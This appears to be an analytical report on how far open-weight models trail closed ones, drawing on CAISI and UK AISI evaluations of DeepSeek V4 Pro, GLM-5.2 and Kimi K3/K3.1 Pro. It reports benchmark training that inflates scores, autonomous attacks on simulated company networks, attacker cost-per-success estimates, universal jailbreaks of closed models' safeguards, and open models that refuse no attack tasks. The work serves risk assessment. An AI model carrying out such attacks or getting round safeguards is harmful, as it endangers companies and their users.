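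Hosting may also distort the measured lag. People who run private tests often don't want to send their tasks to a Chinese developer, so they use outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the data. These hosts sometimes run a model with bugs or poor settings, which makes it perform slightly below its real level. The analysts warn that this would lengthen the measured lag, especially on private tests, and that small losses of quality are hard to detect. CAISI ran the weights itself, so bad hosting cannot explain its eight-month estimate.

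The usual explanation for the split is that developers train towards public benchmarks. They can do this without the answers by building or buying reinforcement learning environments (sets of practice tasks with an automatic checker) that closely resemble a well-known test. The model then gets better at that kind of task, but the skill may not carry over to less familiar ones. Lambert (2026) writes in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that the leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new environments, and that the companies trailing them, often Chinese, buy the same ones later at a steep discount.

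Lambert presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American ones because they want to appear close behind, but he says it would be naive to attribute their success to that focus. Open-weight models are very far behind on ARC-AGI-2 and on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, but they do surprisingly well on many other obscure tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that Kimi K3 can outscore Claude Fable 5 on their set of four agentic benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

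V4 Pro's results fit this explanation. DeepSeek's report includes none of the three tests on which V4 Pro did worst. Secrecy can't account for all three results, because CTF-Archive is a public benchmark. V4 Pro was much closer to the closed models on SWE-Bench Verified and GPQA-Diamond, which every developer reports. But the same pattern would appear if V4 Pro were simply worse at hard and unfamiliar tasks.

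A different set of tests also gives a lag of about two months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index, which combines about ten tests, and found V4 Pro level with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed model 2.2 months older. That was the shortest lag for any of the 23 open-weight models that had set a record on the index. But Epoch AI's September scores put V4 Pro just below GPT-5, in line with CAISI's result.

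Eight months is the better estimate for work that a model has not been trained on. This matters for hacking because attackers usually look for flaws in software that no benchmark covers. The two-month estimate is still useful for routine programming and mathematics, where V4 Pro performs like a recent closed model.

### Objections to CAISI's evaluation

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, attribute the large gap to CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI's weighting supports them. It gives every domain the same weight and divides that weight equally among the benchmarks in the domain. Hacking and abstract reasoning had one benchmark each in this evaluation, so each of those two tests counts for a fifth of the total. PortBench shares its domain with SWE-Bench Verified and counts for a tenth. Together, the three tests make up half the weight. (This calculation,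 the author's, covers only the nine tests that V4 Pro took. CAISI used 16 benchmarks to build the full scale.)

CAISI can reply that it committed to these tests beforehand, so it didn't pick them to produce a gap. The other six tests also could not have shown much of a gap. On each of them, GPT-5.4 mini scored within ten points of GPT-5.5, although it is a far weaker model overall. On CTF-Archive and PortBench, it was more than 35 points behind. Leaving out the disputed tests would remove most of the evidence that separates good models from very good ones. The objection still has some force, because the eight-month estimate depends heavily on three tests, and V4 Pro's score on one of them is partly inferred.

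Brand and Lambert also point out that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. CAISI averaged every model's scores over all tasks. The official scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are about six points higher than CAISI's, so its method seems to have lowered the American models' scores too.

PortBench is harder to defend because nobody outside CAISI can inspect the tasks or rerun the test. As of May, CAISI had only promised to publish a detailed description. If it published the tasks, developers could train on them. Even without PortBench, there is still a case for a large gap. V4 Pro scored 33 points below GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to another organisation, and 39 points below it on CTF-Archive, which outsiders can run.

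The most substantial criticism concerns elicitation. CAISI gave every model the same simple agent loop and a fixed token budget. Brand and Lambert argue that this understates what models can do, since developers train them to work inside more elaborate coding tools such as Claude Code. They want evaluators to give each model the tool and prompts that suit it best. But a shared setup prevents any model from benefiting from an evaluator's extra effort, and it holds back closed models too.

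CAISI's test setup may hold V4 Pro back more than Opus 4.6. On SWE-Bench Verified, V4 Pro scored 80.6% in DeepSeek's tests and 74% in CAISI's, while Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in DeepSeek's table and 79% in CAISI's tests. DeepSeek's tools were hardly more elaborate than CAISI's, with just a command line and a file editor, but DeepSeek allowed up to 500 steps and a very long context window. CAISI's token budget may therefore have lowered V4 Pro's score more than its simple tools did. This is only weak evidence that a user who lets V4 Pro run longer could narrow the gap to Opus 4.6 somewhat, because it comes from one benchmark with a margin of error of almost three points. Brand thinks open-weight models are closer to the closed ones than Lambert does.

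CAISI's cost comparison is also open to criticism. CAISI looked for an American model that was not much worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks and not much more expensive per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI itself says that public benchmarks like those used to choose the model overstate V4 Pro's capability, but the two models also scored fairly close on its overall scale, at 749 and 800 points. The comparison excludes both held-out tests for technical reasons and counts only tasks that both models solved. It also uses the developers' list prices, so it doesn't help much in estimating the cost of running V4 Pro on one's own hardware.

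CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and the government's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it made clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests CAISI probably has a political agenda. DeepSeek also has an interest in the result, and CAISI at least described its method in enough detail for critics to find its weak points.

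The cost results are evidence against a simple bias toward American companies. In September 2025, CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance. In May 2026, it reported that DeepSeek was usually cheaper. The agreement with Epoch AI's scores is stronger evidence, because Epoch AI is not a government body and uses different tests.

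### Is the gap widening?

In the text of its evaluation, CAISI puts the American lead over Chinese models at roughly eight months but doesn't say whether the lead has grown. Many readers concluded that Chinese models were losing ground from a chart of the best American and Chinese models over time, in which Brand and Lambert as well as The Decoder saw a widening gap. The chart compares countries, but the leading open-weight models were Chinese at the time, so it comes close to comparing closed and open-weight models.

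CAISI's earlier evaluations offer a partial check. CAISI tested DeepSeek V3.1 in September 2025 and reported in December on Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI had released on 6 November. The table compares both models with GPT-5 and includes V4 Pro where CAISI reused the benchmark.

| Benchmark | V3.1 | K2 Thinking | V4 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 36.7% | 50.5% | not reported | 65.6% |
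| Cybench (hacking) | 40.0% | 40.0% | not reported | 73.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54.8% | 56.2% | 74% | 63.0% |
| GPQA | 79.3% | 83.8% | 90% | 86.9% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 77.6% | 84.3% | 97% | 91.9% |
| SMT 2025 | 86.2% | 93.1% | 96% | 91.8% |

CAISI called K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on V3.1, although it extended the open-weight frontier. V4 Pro outscored GPT-5 on all four tests that CAISI repeated. CAISI may have changed its setup between the evaluations, so the exact differences are unreliable. Still, the newer and harder tests must have brought V4 Pro's overall result down to GPT-5's level.

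These scores cannot show whether the lag grew. K2 Thinking came out three months after GPT-5 and scored below it on five of the six tests in the table, so it was probably more than three months behind. On the hacking and software tests, it also scored below Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, so its lag on those tests was more than five months. Because both figures are minimums, the true lag in November 2025 could already have been eight months, or it could have been six months and later grown to eight.

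Other measurements disagree about the trend:

| Source | Measure | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| 17-benchmark comparison | private and public tests, separately | growing since January 2025 |
| Brand and Lambert | Epoch AI's index | between 3 and 7 months since DeepSeek-R1 |
| The Decoder | Artificial Analysis index | roughly constant |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | from almost 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 |
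| Cloutier and colleagues | benchmarks chosen for each era | catch-up time halves with each era |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting point. In yaroslavvb's data, the lag was longest when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. In the 17-benchmark comparison, it was shortest around the release of R1, a month later. A trend that begins with V3 therefore shows open-weight models catching up, and one that begins with R1 shows them falling behind.

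The definition of catching up matters as much. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into eras and measure how long open-weight models take to match each era's first leading closed model. By their benchmarks, DeepSeek took eight and a half months to match o1-preview, with an update of R1 in May 2025. The 17-benchmark comparison gave a lag of 4.3 months for several score levels because the original R1 had already reached them. In the current era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, which is close to the claimed halving, but GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. The halving is interesting, but it is a weak basis for a forecast because it rests on only three eras.

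Mozilla, which promotes open models, found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months in METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. That length doubled every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates continued, open-weight models would catch up with closed ones and then overtake them, but no index had shown this by early December 2026.

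The best evidence for a widening gap is the 17-benchmark comparison, because it found the same trend in two separate sets of tests. Two broad indexes instead show a steady or shrinking lag, though both may overstate the capability of open-weight models if developers train towards the tests they contain. CAISI's next evaluation, in July 2026, found GLM-5.2 level with a closed model six months older. That lag looks two months shorter than V4 Pro's, but CAISI had since dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of the three tests on which V4 Pro had done worst.

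## GLM-5.2: the lag in hacking ability

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. In July, AISI published its first public measurement of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. It put GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model it had tested, four months behind on a set of short tasks and seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company network. In AISI's internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

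### Seventy short tasks

Each of AISI's narrow tasks tests a single skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking weak encryption. AISI keeps the tasks private and sorts them by the experience a person would need to solve them. It gives the number of tasks at each level, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes the people whose experience defines each level.

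| Level | Who could typically solve it | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | a data analyst or engineer with little security knowledge | 18 |
| Apprentice | someone with 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | someone with 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | someone with at least 10 years | 8 |

Each model attempted every task five times, for 350 attempts per model. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which are both about four months older. The result is least certain at the expert level, where a single task is worth 12.5 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reads AISI's chart as placing V4 Pro between Opus 4.5 and the older GPT-5.

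The limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt could have made the open-weight models' lag look shorter than it is. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the limit is deliberately low because the best closed models would otherwise succeed too often to be told apart. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit to 50 million tokens let one recent closed model handle tasks that take a human expert about four hours, up from 40 minutes. AISI therefore repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens and its full set of 96 tasks. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed model, so the low limit does not explain the short lag.

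A lag in months can be converted into a difference in task length. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the best models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Length here means the time a human expert needs. At that rate, closed models that are four months ahead can handle tasks

$$2^{4/4.7} \approx 1.8$$

times as long, and closed models that are seven months ahead can handle tasks 2.8 times as long. (The conversion is the author's.) The real difference in June was probably larger, because two closed models from April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had risen well above the trend. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in the set on every attempt, even with the low limit.

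On the narrow tasks, the lag fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–5 months in 2026. The drop is substantial, but it is based on two models from 2026 and on 2025 results that AISI has not published in detail. It also contrasts with the 17-benchmark comparison, in which the lag in general ability had been growing since January 2025.

### A simulated attack on a company

"The Last Ones" is a cyber range, a simulated network of about 20 computers in four sections, in which a model has to carry out a complete attack by itself. The model starts with access to the network and has to work through 32 steps in order, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

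GLM-5.2 completed 11 steps on average, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, got about as far. Opus 4.6, which GLM-5.2 had matched on the narrow tasks, averaged 16 steps in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

On the range, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released seven months earlier. Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best closed models for hacking even when it was new, so V4 Pro was more than seven months behind the best closed models on this test. The published figure of four to seven months therefore applies to GLM-5.2 on both tests, but to V4 Pro only on the narrow tasks.

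AISI found broadly similar results on its other ranges, but it treats all its range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. The dates are also coarse, because AISI's April chart of The Last Ones includes no closed model released between Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and the two February models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. If GLM-5.2 had got a step or two further, the closest closed model might have been one from February, and the lag would have been four months on both tests.

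### Missing skill or missing endurance

In the simulated attack, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, where it stalled. AISI cannot tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long operation going.

Endurance is a separate ability partly because a model cannot hold 100 million tokens in its context window at once. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in AISI's long runs, the model replaces the older part of the record with its own summary when the record gets too long. A model could be good at every step and still fail because it left something important out of a summary.

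Small differences in reliability also add up over a long chain. Suppose a model completes each step with probability *p* and stops at its first failure. The average number of steps it completes is then

$$p + p^2 + \dots + p^{32}$$

With *p* = 92% the average is about 11 steps, and with *p* = 95% it is about 15. These two imaginary models would differ by only three points on a test of separate tasks, but by four steps on the range, which is nearly the distance between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6. The example is too simple, because real models can retry a step, but it shows that GLM-5.2 could be close to Opus 4.6 in skill and still fall well behind it on the range.

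Earlier evidence also suggested that open-weight models do worse on long tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put them four months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and up to eight months behind on METR's measure of task length. It suggested that open models may struggle more with long tasks, or that their developers may tune them for popular benchmarks. Tuning is a weaker explanation for GLM-5.2's hacking results, since its better score came on private tasks, although a developer could train on the many similar hacking puzzles that are public. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspects that open-weight models generalise less well than closed ones, which is also compatible with AISI's data.

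A lack of tokens is a less likely cause of GLM-5.2's lag. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of the five closed models they studied on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million tokens, so those models' scores understate their ability. Sonnet 4.5 had stopped improving at a low level and seemed to have reached its limit. GLM-5.2's stall looks more like Sonnet 4.5's.

Starting GLM-5.2 at step 12 with everything it would have learned by then could separate skill from endurance. If it carried on easily, endurance was the problem. AISI has similarly tested models on individual stages of another range, but the July study includes no such test of GLM-5.2.

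The four-month lag on single skills is the more relevant figure for a skilled attacker, who can take over when the model gets stuck and then hand the work back. An attacker who needs the model to do everything would have to wait longer.

### What an attempt costs

AISI also compared costs, using the prices that the developers advertised in July 2026. The ratios in the last column are the author's.

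| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One narrow task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | 2.5 |
| One narrow task | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4 Pro: $0.28 | 45 |
| 100 million tokens on a range | Opus 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 | 1.8 |
| 100 million tokens on a range | Opus 4.5: $85 | V4 Pro: $1.19 | 71 |

The costs per task cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved on every attempt, so these tasks were easy for both. The two pairs may not have solved the same tasks. AISI ran the open-weight models through third-party hosting companies, whose prices may differ from the developers' own.

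GLM-5.2's cost advantage over Opus 4.6 is larger per task than per token, which suggests that it needed about a quarter fewer tokens. V4 Pro seems to have needed about 1.6 times as many tokens as Opus 4.5, but its tokens were so cheap that this hardly mattered. Both estimates assume that the mix of input and output tokens was similar on the tasks and on the range.

A capability score usually leaves price out, although a cheap model can make up for a low success rate with more attempts. The security company Irregular therefore proposes a measure called cost per success, which AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* defines as the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose Opus 4.5 solves some task half the time at $12.50 an attempt, and V4 Pro solves it only 5% of the time at $0.28. A success then costs $25 with Opus and $5.60 with V4 Pro. For the price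 of one Opus attempt, an attacker could run V4 Pro 44 times, and the chance of at least one success would be

$$1 - 0.95^{44} \approx 90\%$$

The success rates are invented, and the calculation assumes the attempts are independent. If V4 Pro cannot do the task at all, making 44 attempts instead of one does not help.

The money saved could also pay for longer attempts. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate on its hacking tasks by about the same amount. GLM-5.2's price advantage over Opus 4.6 is enough for a little over one doubling, and V4 Pro's advantage over Opus 4.5 is enough for more than five. But V4 Pro may not benefit from the extra tokens, because on the range it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which had itself stopped improving with more tokens.

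Repeated attempts are also less useful against a company that notices failed attacks, because the first few may alert its security staff. They help more when an attacker can search a copy of some software for flaws in private, or try many poorly defended targets.

Much of the 45-fold saving comes from comparing against Opus 4.5, an expensive model. In CAISI's May comparison, the small closed model GPT-5.4 mini matched V4 Pro on hacking puzzles at a broadly similar cost. V4 Pro's low price therefore matters mainly to attackers whose accounts OpenAI would close.

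### CAISI's results for the same model

CAISI finished its own assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July. It judged the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. The table gives CAISI's scores in per cent. It omits the three mathematics tests, on which all five models scored 95% or more.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
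|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (software, held-out) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

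ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the official fix, and is scored on how much control its attack gains over the program. The test measures whether a model can exploit a flaw that someone else has found. GLM-5.2 scored about half as high as GPT-5.5. UK AISI and CAISI later reported its score as 24%, which does not change the ranking.

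CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. GLM-5.2 solved 39% of them, and Opus 4.6 had solved 46% in CAISI's May evaluation. With 285 puzzles, each score has a standard error of about three points, so the difference could be due to chance. CAISI based its comparison of the two models on its hacking scale, which combines these two tests with two older ones, Cybench and CVE-Bench.

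Hacking was one of V4 Pro's weakest subjects, but GLM-5.2 lags less in hacking than it does overall. Its PortBench score helps explain the longer overall lag, since it was slightly below V4 Pro's and far below the 60% that Opus 4.6 had reached. That score also contradicts Z.ai's earlier claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai published no hacking scores.

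Both of CAISI's current hacking tests are public, so training on similar puzzles might have raised GLM-5.2's scores. But AISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, and it used private tasks, which makes a four-month lag on short hacking tasks fairly credible. Their agreement is weak evidence about long attacks, though, because CAISI did not use a cyber range in this assessment.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 performed on par with leading American models when two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, tested it on investigating security incidents and finding vulnerabilities. CAISI's results do not necessarily conflict with this, since ExploitBench starts after someone has found the vulnerability. A model could be as good as GPT-5.5 at finding vulnerabilities and still be much worse at turning them into working attacks.

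### How far the results carry over to real attacks

The Last Ones is easier than a real, well-defended network. It has no defensive software or people watching for intruders, and models aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The designers also built in a route to the end. AISI's scores therefore overstate what every model could do to a well-defended company. The lag between open and closed models may be less affected, since both benefit from the same omissions, unless one kind would set off many more alarms than the other.

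AISI has since built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one with stronger security controls and no planted route. The two models in the title solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never solved it.

On the other hand, AISI tested the open-weight models without special tuning, which probably lowered their scores slightly. In an experiment described in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools they gave to one leading model, and its success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by almost 10 percentage points. Their best setup reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. Similar tuning would presumably help closed models too, so it might not shorten the lag much, but it would still make GLM-5.2 more dangerous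 than AISI's scores suggest.

### The preparation window

AISI infers from this lag that defenders with access to the best closed models have roughly four to seven months to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* called this period an adaptation buffer. AISI supports the advice of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that organisations should get basic security in order and use AI in their defence.

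The argument depends on the closed models' safeguards, which are imperfect. By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. A universal jailbreak is a way around the safeguards that works for many kinds of harmful request. Some attackers can therefore misuse a closed model during the window, though doing so takes time and risks detection.

Defenders also need enough time to act. A large software company with early access to a closed model may get a lot done in four months. A small firm without its own security staff has to rely on others to find the flaws and then install the fixes itself, which may take most of that time.

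AISI's study supports Clark's conclusion that the gap between controlled and freely available hacking ability is shrinking if the gap is measured as a lag in time, but the gap in scores on The Last Ones was widening. The best average for a closed model rose from 16 steps for Opus 4.6, released in February, to 22 for the version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in April. By late July the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, while GLM-5.2 had reached 11. Defenders with access to the best closed models had a large advantage that summer, but they stood to lose much of it if an open-weight model made a similar gain.

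AISI warns that its results do not predict whether or when open-weight models will match those released since the leap, because GLM-5.2 had caught up only with earlier models. If the lag of four to seven months also applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, an open-weight model would match it between early August and early November 2026.

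## Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro: a forecast tested

The first real check on that forecast was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI published on 4 November 2026. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model is about as good at attacking simulated company networks as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, was far behind the best closed models in July.

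### The jump of April 2026

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compares new models with a straight trend line that starts in early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line (90% interval 3 to 13 months). At the trend's pace, closed models would not have reached its score until November. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

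Some early comparisons made Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 look equal, partly because evaluators had used an early internal version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5 in capability. The version that Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April was much stronger. Scores on several benchmarks were also so close to the maximum that a better model could hardly score higher. AISI's results on The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack, show a similar difference between versions. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported 6 of 10 for a newer version and 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

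Most benchmarks in the index measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview's jump in that skill clear. It could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws, because companies had also started spending far more on the search. The security start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Open-weight models were therefore probably further behind in exploiting flaws than in finding them.

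### Same delay or same speed

Adding four to seven months to a closed model's release date assumes that open-weight models follow the closed frontier at a fixed delay, jumps included. In symbols,

$$O(t) = C(t - L)$$

where *C* is the level of the best closed model, *O* that of the best open-weight model, and *L* the lag. An open-weight model would then match Mythos Preview between 7 August and 7 November 2026, and GPT-5.5 between 23 August and 23 November.

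Open-weight developers might instead keep improving at their old speed, so that a sudden jump by closed models lengthens the lag. The old trend line reaches Mythos Preview's level in November 2026. If open-weight models trail that line by four to seven months, they reach it between March and June 2027. If the jump was only three months of progress, the low end of Epoch AI's interval, they reach it earlier, between November 2026 and February 2027. The author's calculation is rough because it takes the size of the jump from Epoch AI's index and the lag from AISI's tests.

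The July results could not decide between the two, which is why AISI warned against using its lag as a prediction.

### Kimi K3 in July

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment on 23 July. They ran only a few tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. The table adds the leading models' ExploitBench scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

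| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Full exploits in 41 ExploitBench tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average steps on The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | not reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which awards credit for 16 stages of control over the browser engine V8. The last stage is running any code the attacker likes. K3 got through about five stages on average and never reached the last one, so its score reflects partial progress rather than full exploits of a third of the flaws. The lack of full exploits is unlikely to be bad luck, because a model with just a 7% chance of a full exploit on each task would achieve at least one across 41 tasks about 95% of the time.

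The leading models in the table were also stronger than the April models in the forecast, and K3 was closer to the April models. On The Last Ones, a network attack test, K3 got one step further on average than Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released five months earlier, in February, but stopped five steps short of the first version of Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, it scored below both April models, GPT-5.5 (41%) and Mythos Preview (57%). K3 came out three weeks before the earliest date in the forecast, so the shortfall doesn't count against the forecast.

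The single complete attack also matters, because Opus 4.6 had never completed one. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way into the network. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

### What one benchmark can measure

UK AISI and CAISI also placed K3 on CAISI's hacking scale, using ExploitBench alone. The other models' positions came from more tasks and more kinds of hacking, and K3 has a wider margin of error. A simplified calculation shows how wide such a margin can be. If the 41 tasks were simple passes and fails and K3 passed 32% of them, the 95% margin on the natural logarithm of its odds would be

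$$1.96 \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{41 \times 0.32 \times 0.68}} \approx 0.66$$

in either direction. Since *e* to the power 0.66 is about 1.9, K3's true odds of success could be nearly twice the estimate or little more than half of it. On CAISI's scale that is about 115 points up or down. (ExploitBench gives partial credit, so the real margin is probably somewhat smaller.)

The other weakness is that all 41 flaws are in one browser engine, and more attempts at the same tasks would not fix that. If browser exploits are the only data, a model that is bad at them but good at moving through networks gets a low score for hacking overall. K3 may be such a model, since it did relatively better on The Last Ones.

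The Decoder suggests a reason for K3's weakness at exploits. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distillation, that is, of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would have taught K3 little about exploits even if they taught it a lot about programming. This explanation is a guess, and it depends on the accusation being true. If it is right, open-weight models might stay behind in hacking for longer than in other subjects, because their developers would lack the best examples to copy.

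### Kimi K3.1 Pro on better-protected networks

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a developer trains an existing model on particular kinds of work. Moonshot used reinforcement learning on practice tasks from hundreds of subjects. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports especially large gains on tasks that require repeated coding, tool use and debugging. These gains matter for security because a long network attack requires the same persistence.

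AISI compared K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 on three ranges it had built since the spring. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the details:

| Range | Starting point and protection | K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | inside a small company network with antivirus on every machine | 3 of 10 attempts complete; 20 of 23 steps on average | 2 of 10 complete; 19 steps on average |
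| Doing Life Advanced | outside the network, with no passwords and one vulnerable website to attack | 1 of 10 complete | 0 of 10 complete; 21 of 23 steps at best |
| Zero Energy | a security-reviewed network with no planted route | 0 of 12 complete | 0 of 12 complete |

Both models used the same agent software and the tools in Kali Linux, an operating system made for security testing. They had no internet access and could use up to 200 million tokens per attempt, twice the limit on The Last Ones. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but tested K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offered it to customers. K3.1 Pro refused no tasks.

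Doing Life has some of the defences that The Last Ones lacked. It runs real-time antivirus, disables weaker login methods, and cryptographically signs network traffic to make tampering harder. Both models got around the antivirus. The advanced version also has current security updates and accounts with fewer privileges.

The networks are still easier than many real ones. Like The Last Ones, they have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Both versions of Doing Life contain a route the designers put there, and none of the ranges includes cloud services, which many companies depend on.

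A successful K3.1 Pro attack cost about $42. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, notes that AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5. An attacker also has to pay for failed attempts. If those cost as much as successful ones, each complete attack costs an average of about $140 on Doing Life, where three in ten attempts worked, and $420 on the advanced version, where one in ten did. These averages are this report's calculations, and the true costs may be higher if failed attempts run until the token limit. Even $420 is very little for an attack on a whole company network.

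K3.1 Pro came out three months after K3 and is built on the same base model. AISI has not published results for both on the same range, so the size of the improvement is unknown. But further training could evidently improve on K3's July scores. Anyone with K3's weights and enough computing power could have done that training, as Moonshot did. An evaluator who tests a newly released open-weight model therefore measures what it can do before others train it further.

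The result also makes The Decoder's explanation less convincing as a forecast. Even if Anthropic's filters kept some hacking skills out of K3, Moonshot found another way to teach the ones that AISI's ranges require. The explanation could still hold for exploit development, which AISI's December test did not cover.

### The lag depends on the dates

Moonshot opened K3.1 Pro to users on 23 October and published the weights twelve days later. The table gives the author's calculation of the number of months from three closed models to each date.

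| Closed model | Released | Until launch on 23 October | Until weights on 4 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | 4.5 | 4.9 |

The lag behind Mythos 5 was about four and a half months at launch, the figure in Faisal's account. Launch is the right date for measuring how quickly Moonshot caught up. For misuse, the date the weights were released matters more, because Moonshot could monitor users and close accounts only until then.

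Comparing against a different closed model changes the lag by up to two months, far more than the twelve days between launch and the release of the weights. Anthropic's own tests, which Epoch AI quotes, put Mythos 5 only modestly above Mythos Preview, and AISI's comparison was too small to detect a modest difference. K3.1 Pro might therefore have reached Mythos Preview's level but fallen slightly short of Mythos 5's, in which case its lag is closer to seven months than to five. AISI did not report results for Mythos Preview on the new ranges, so this is uncertain.

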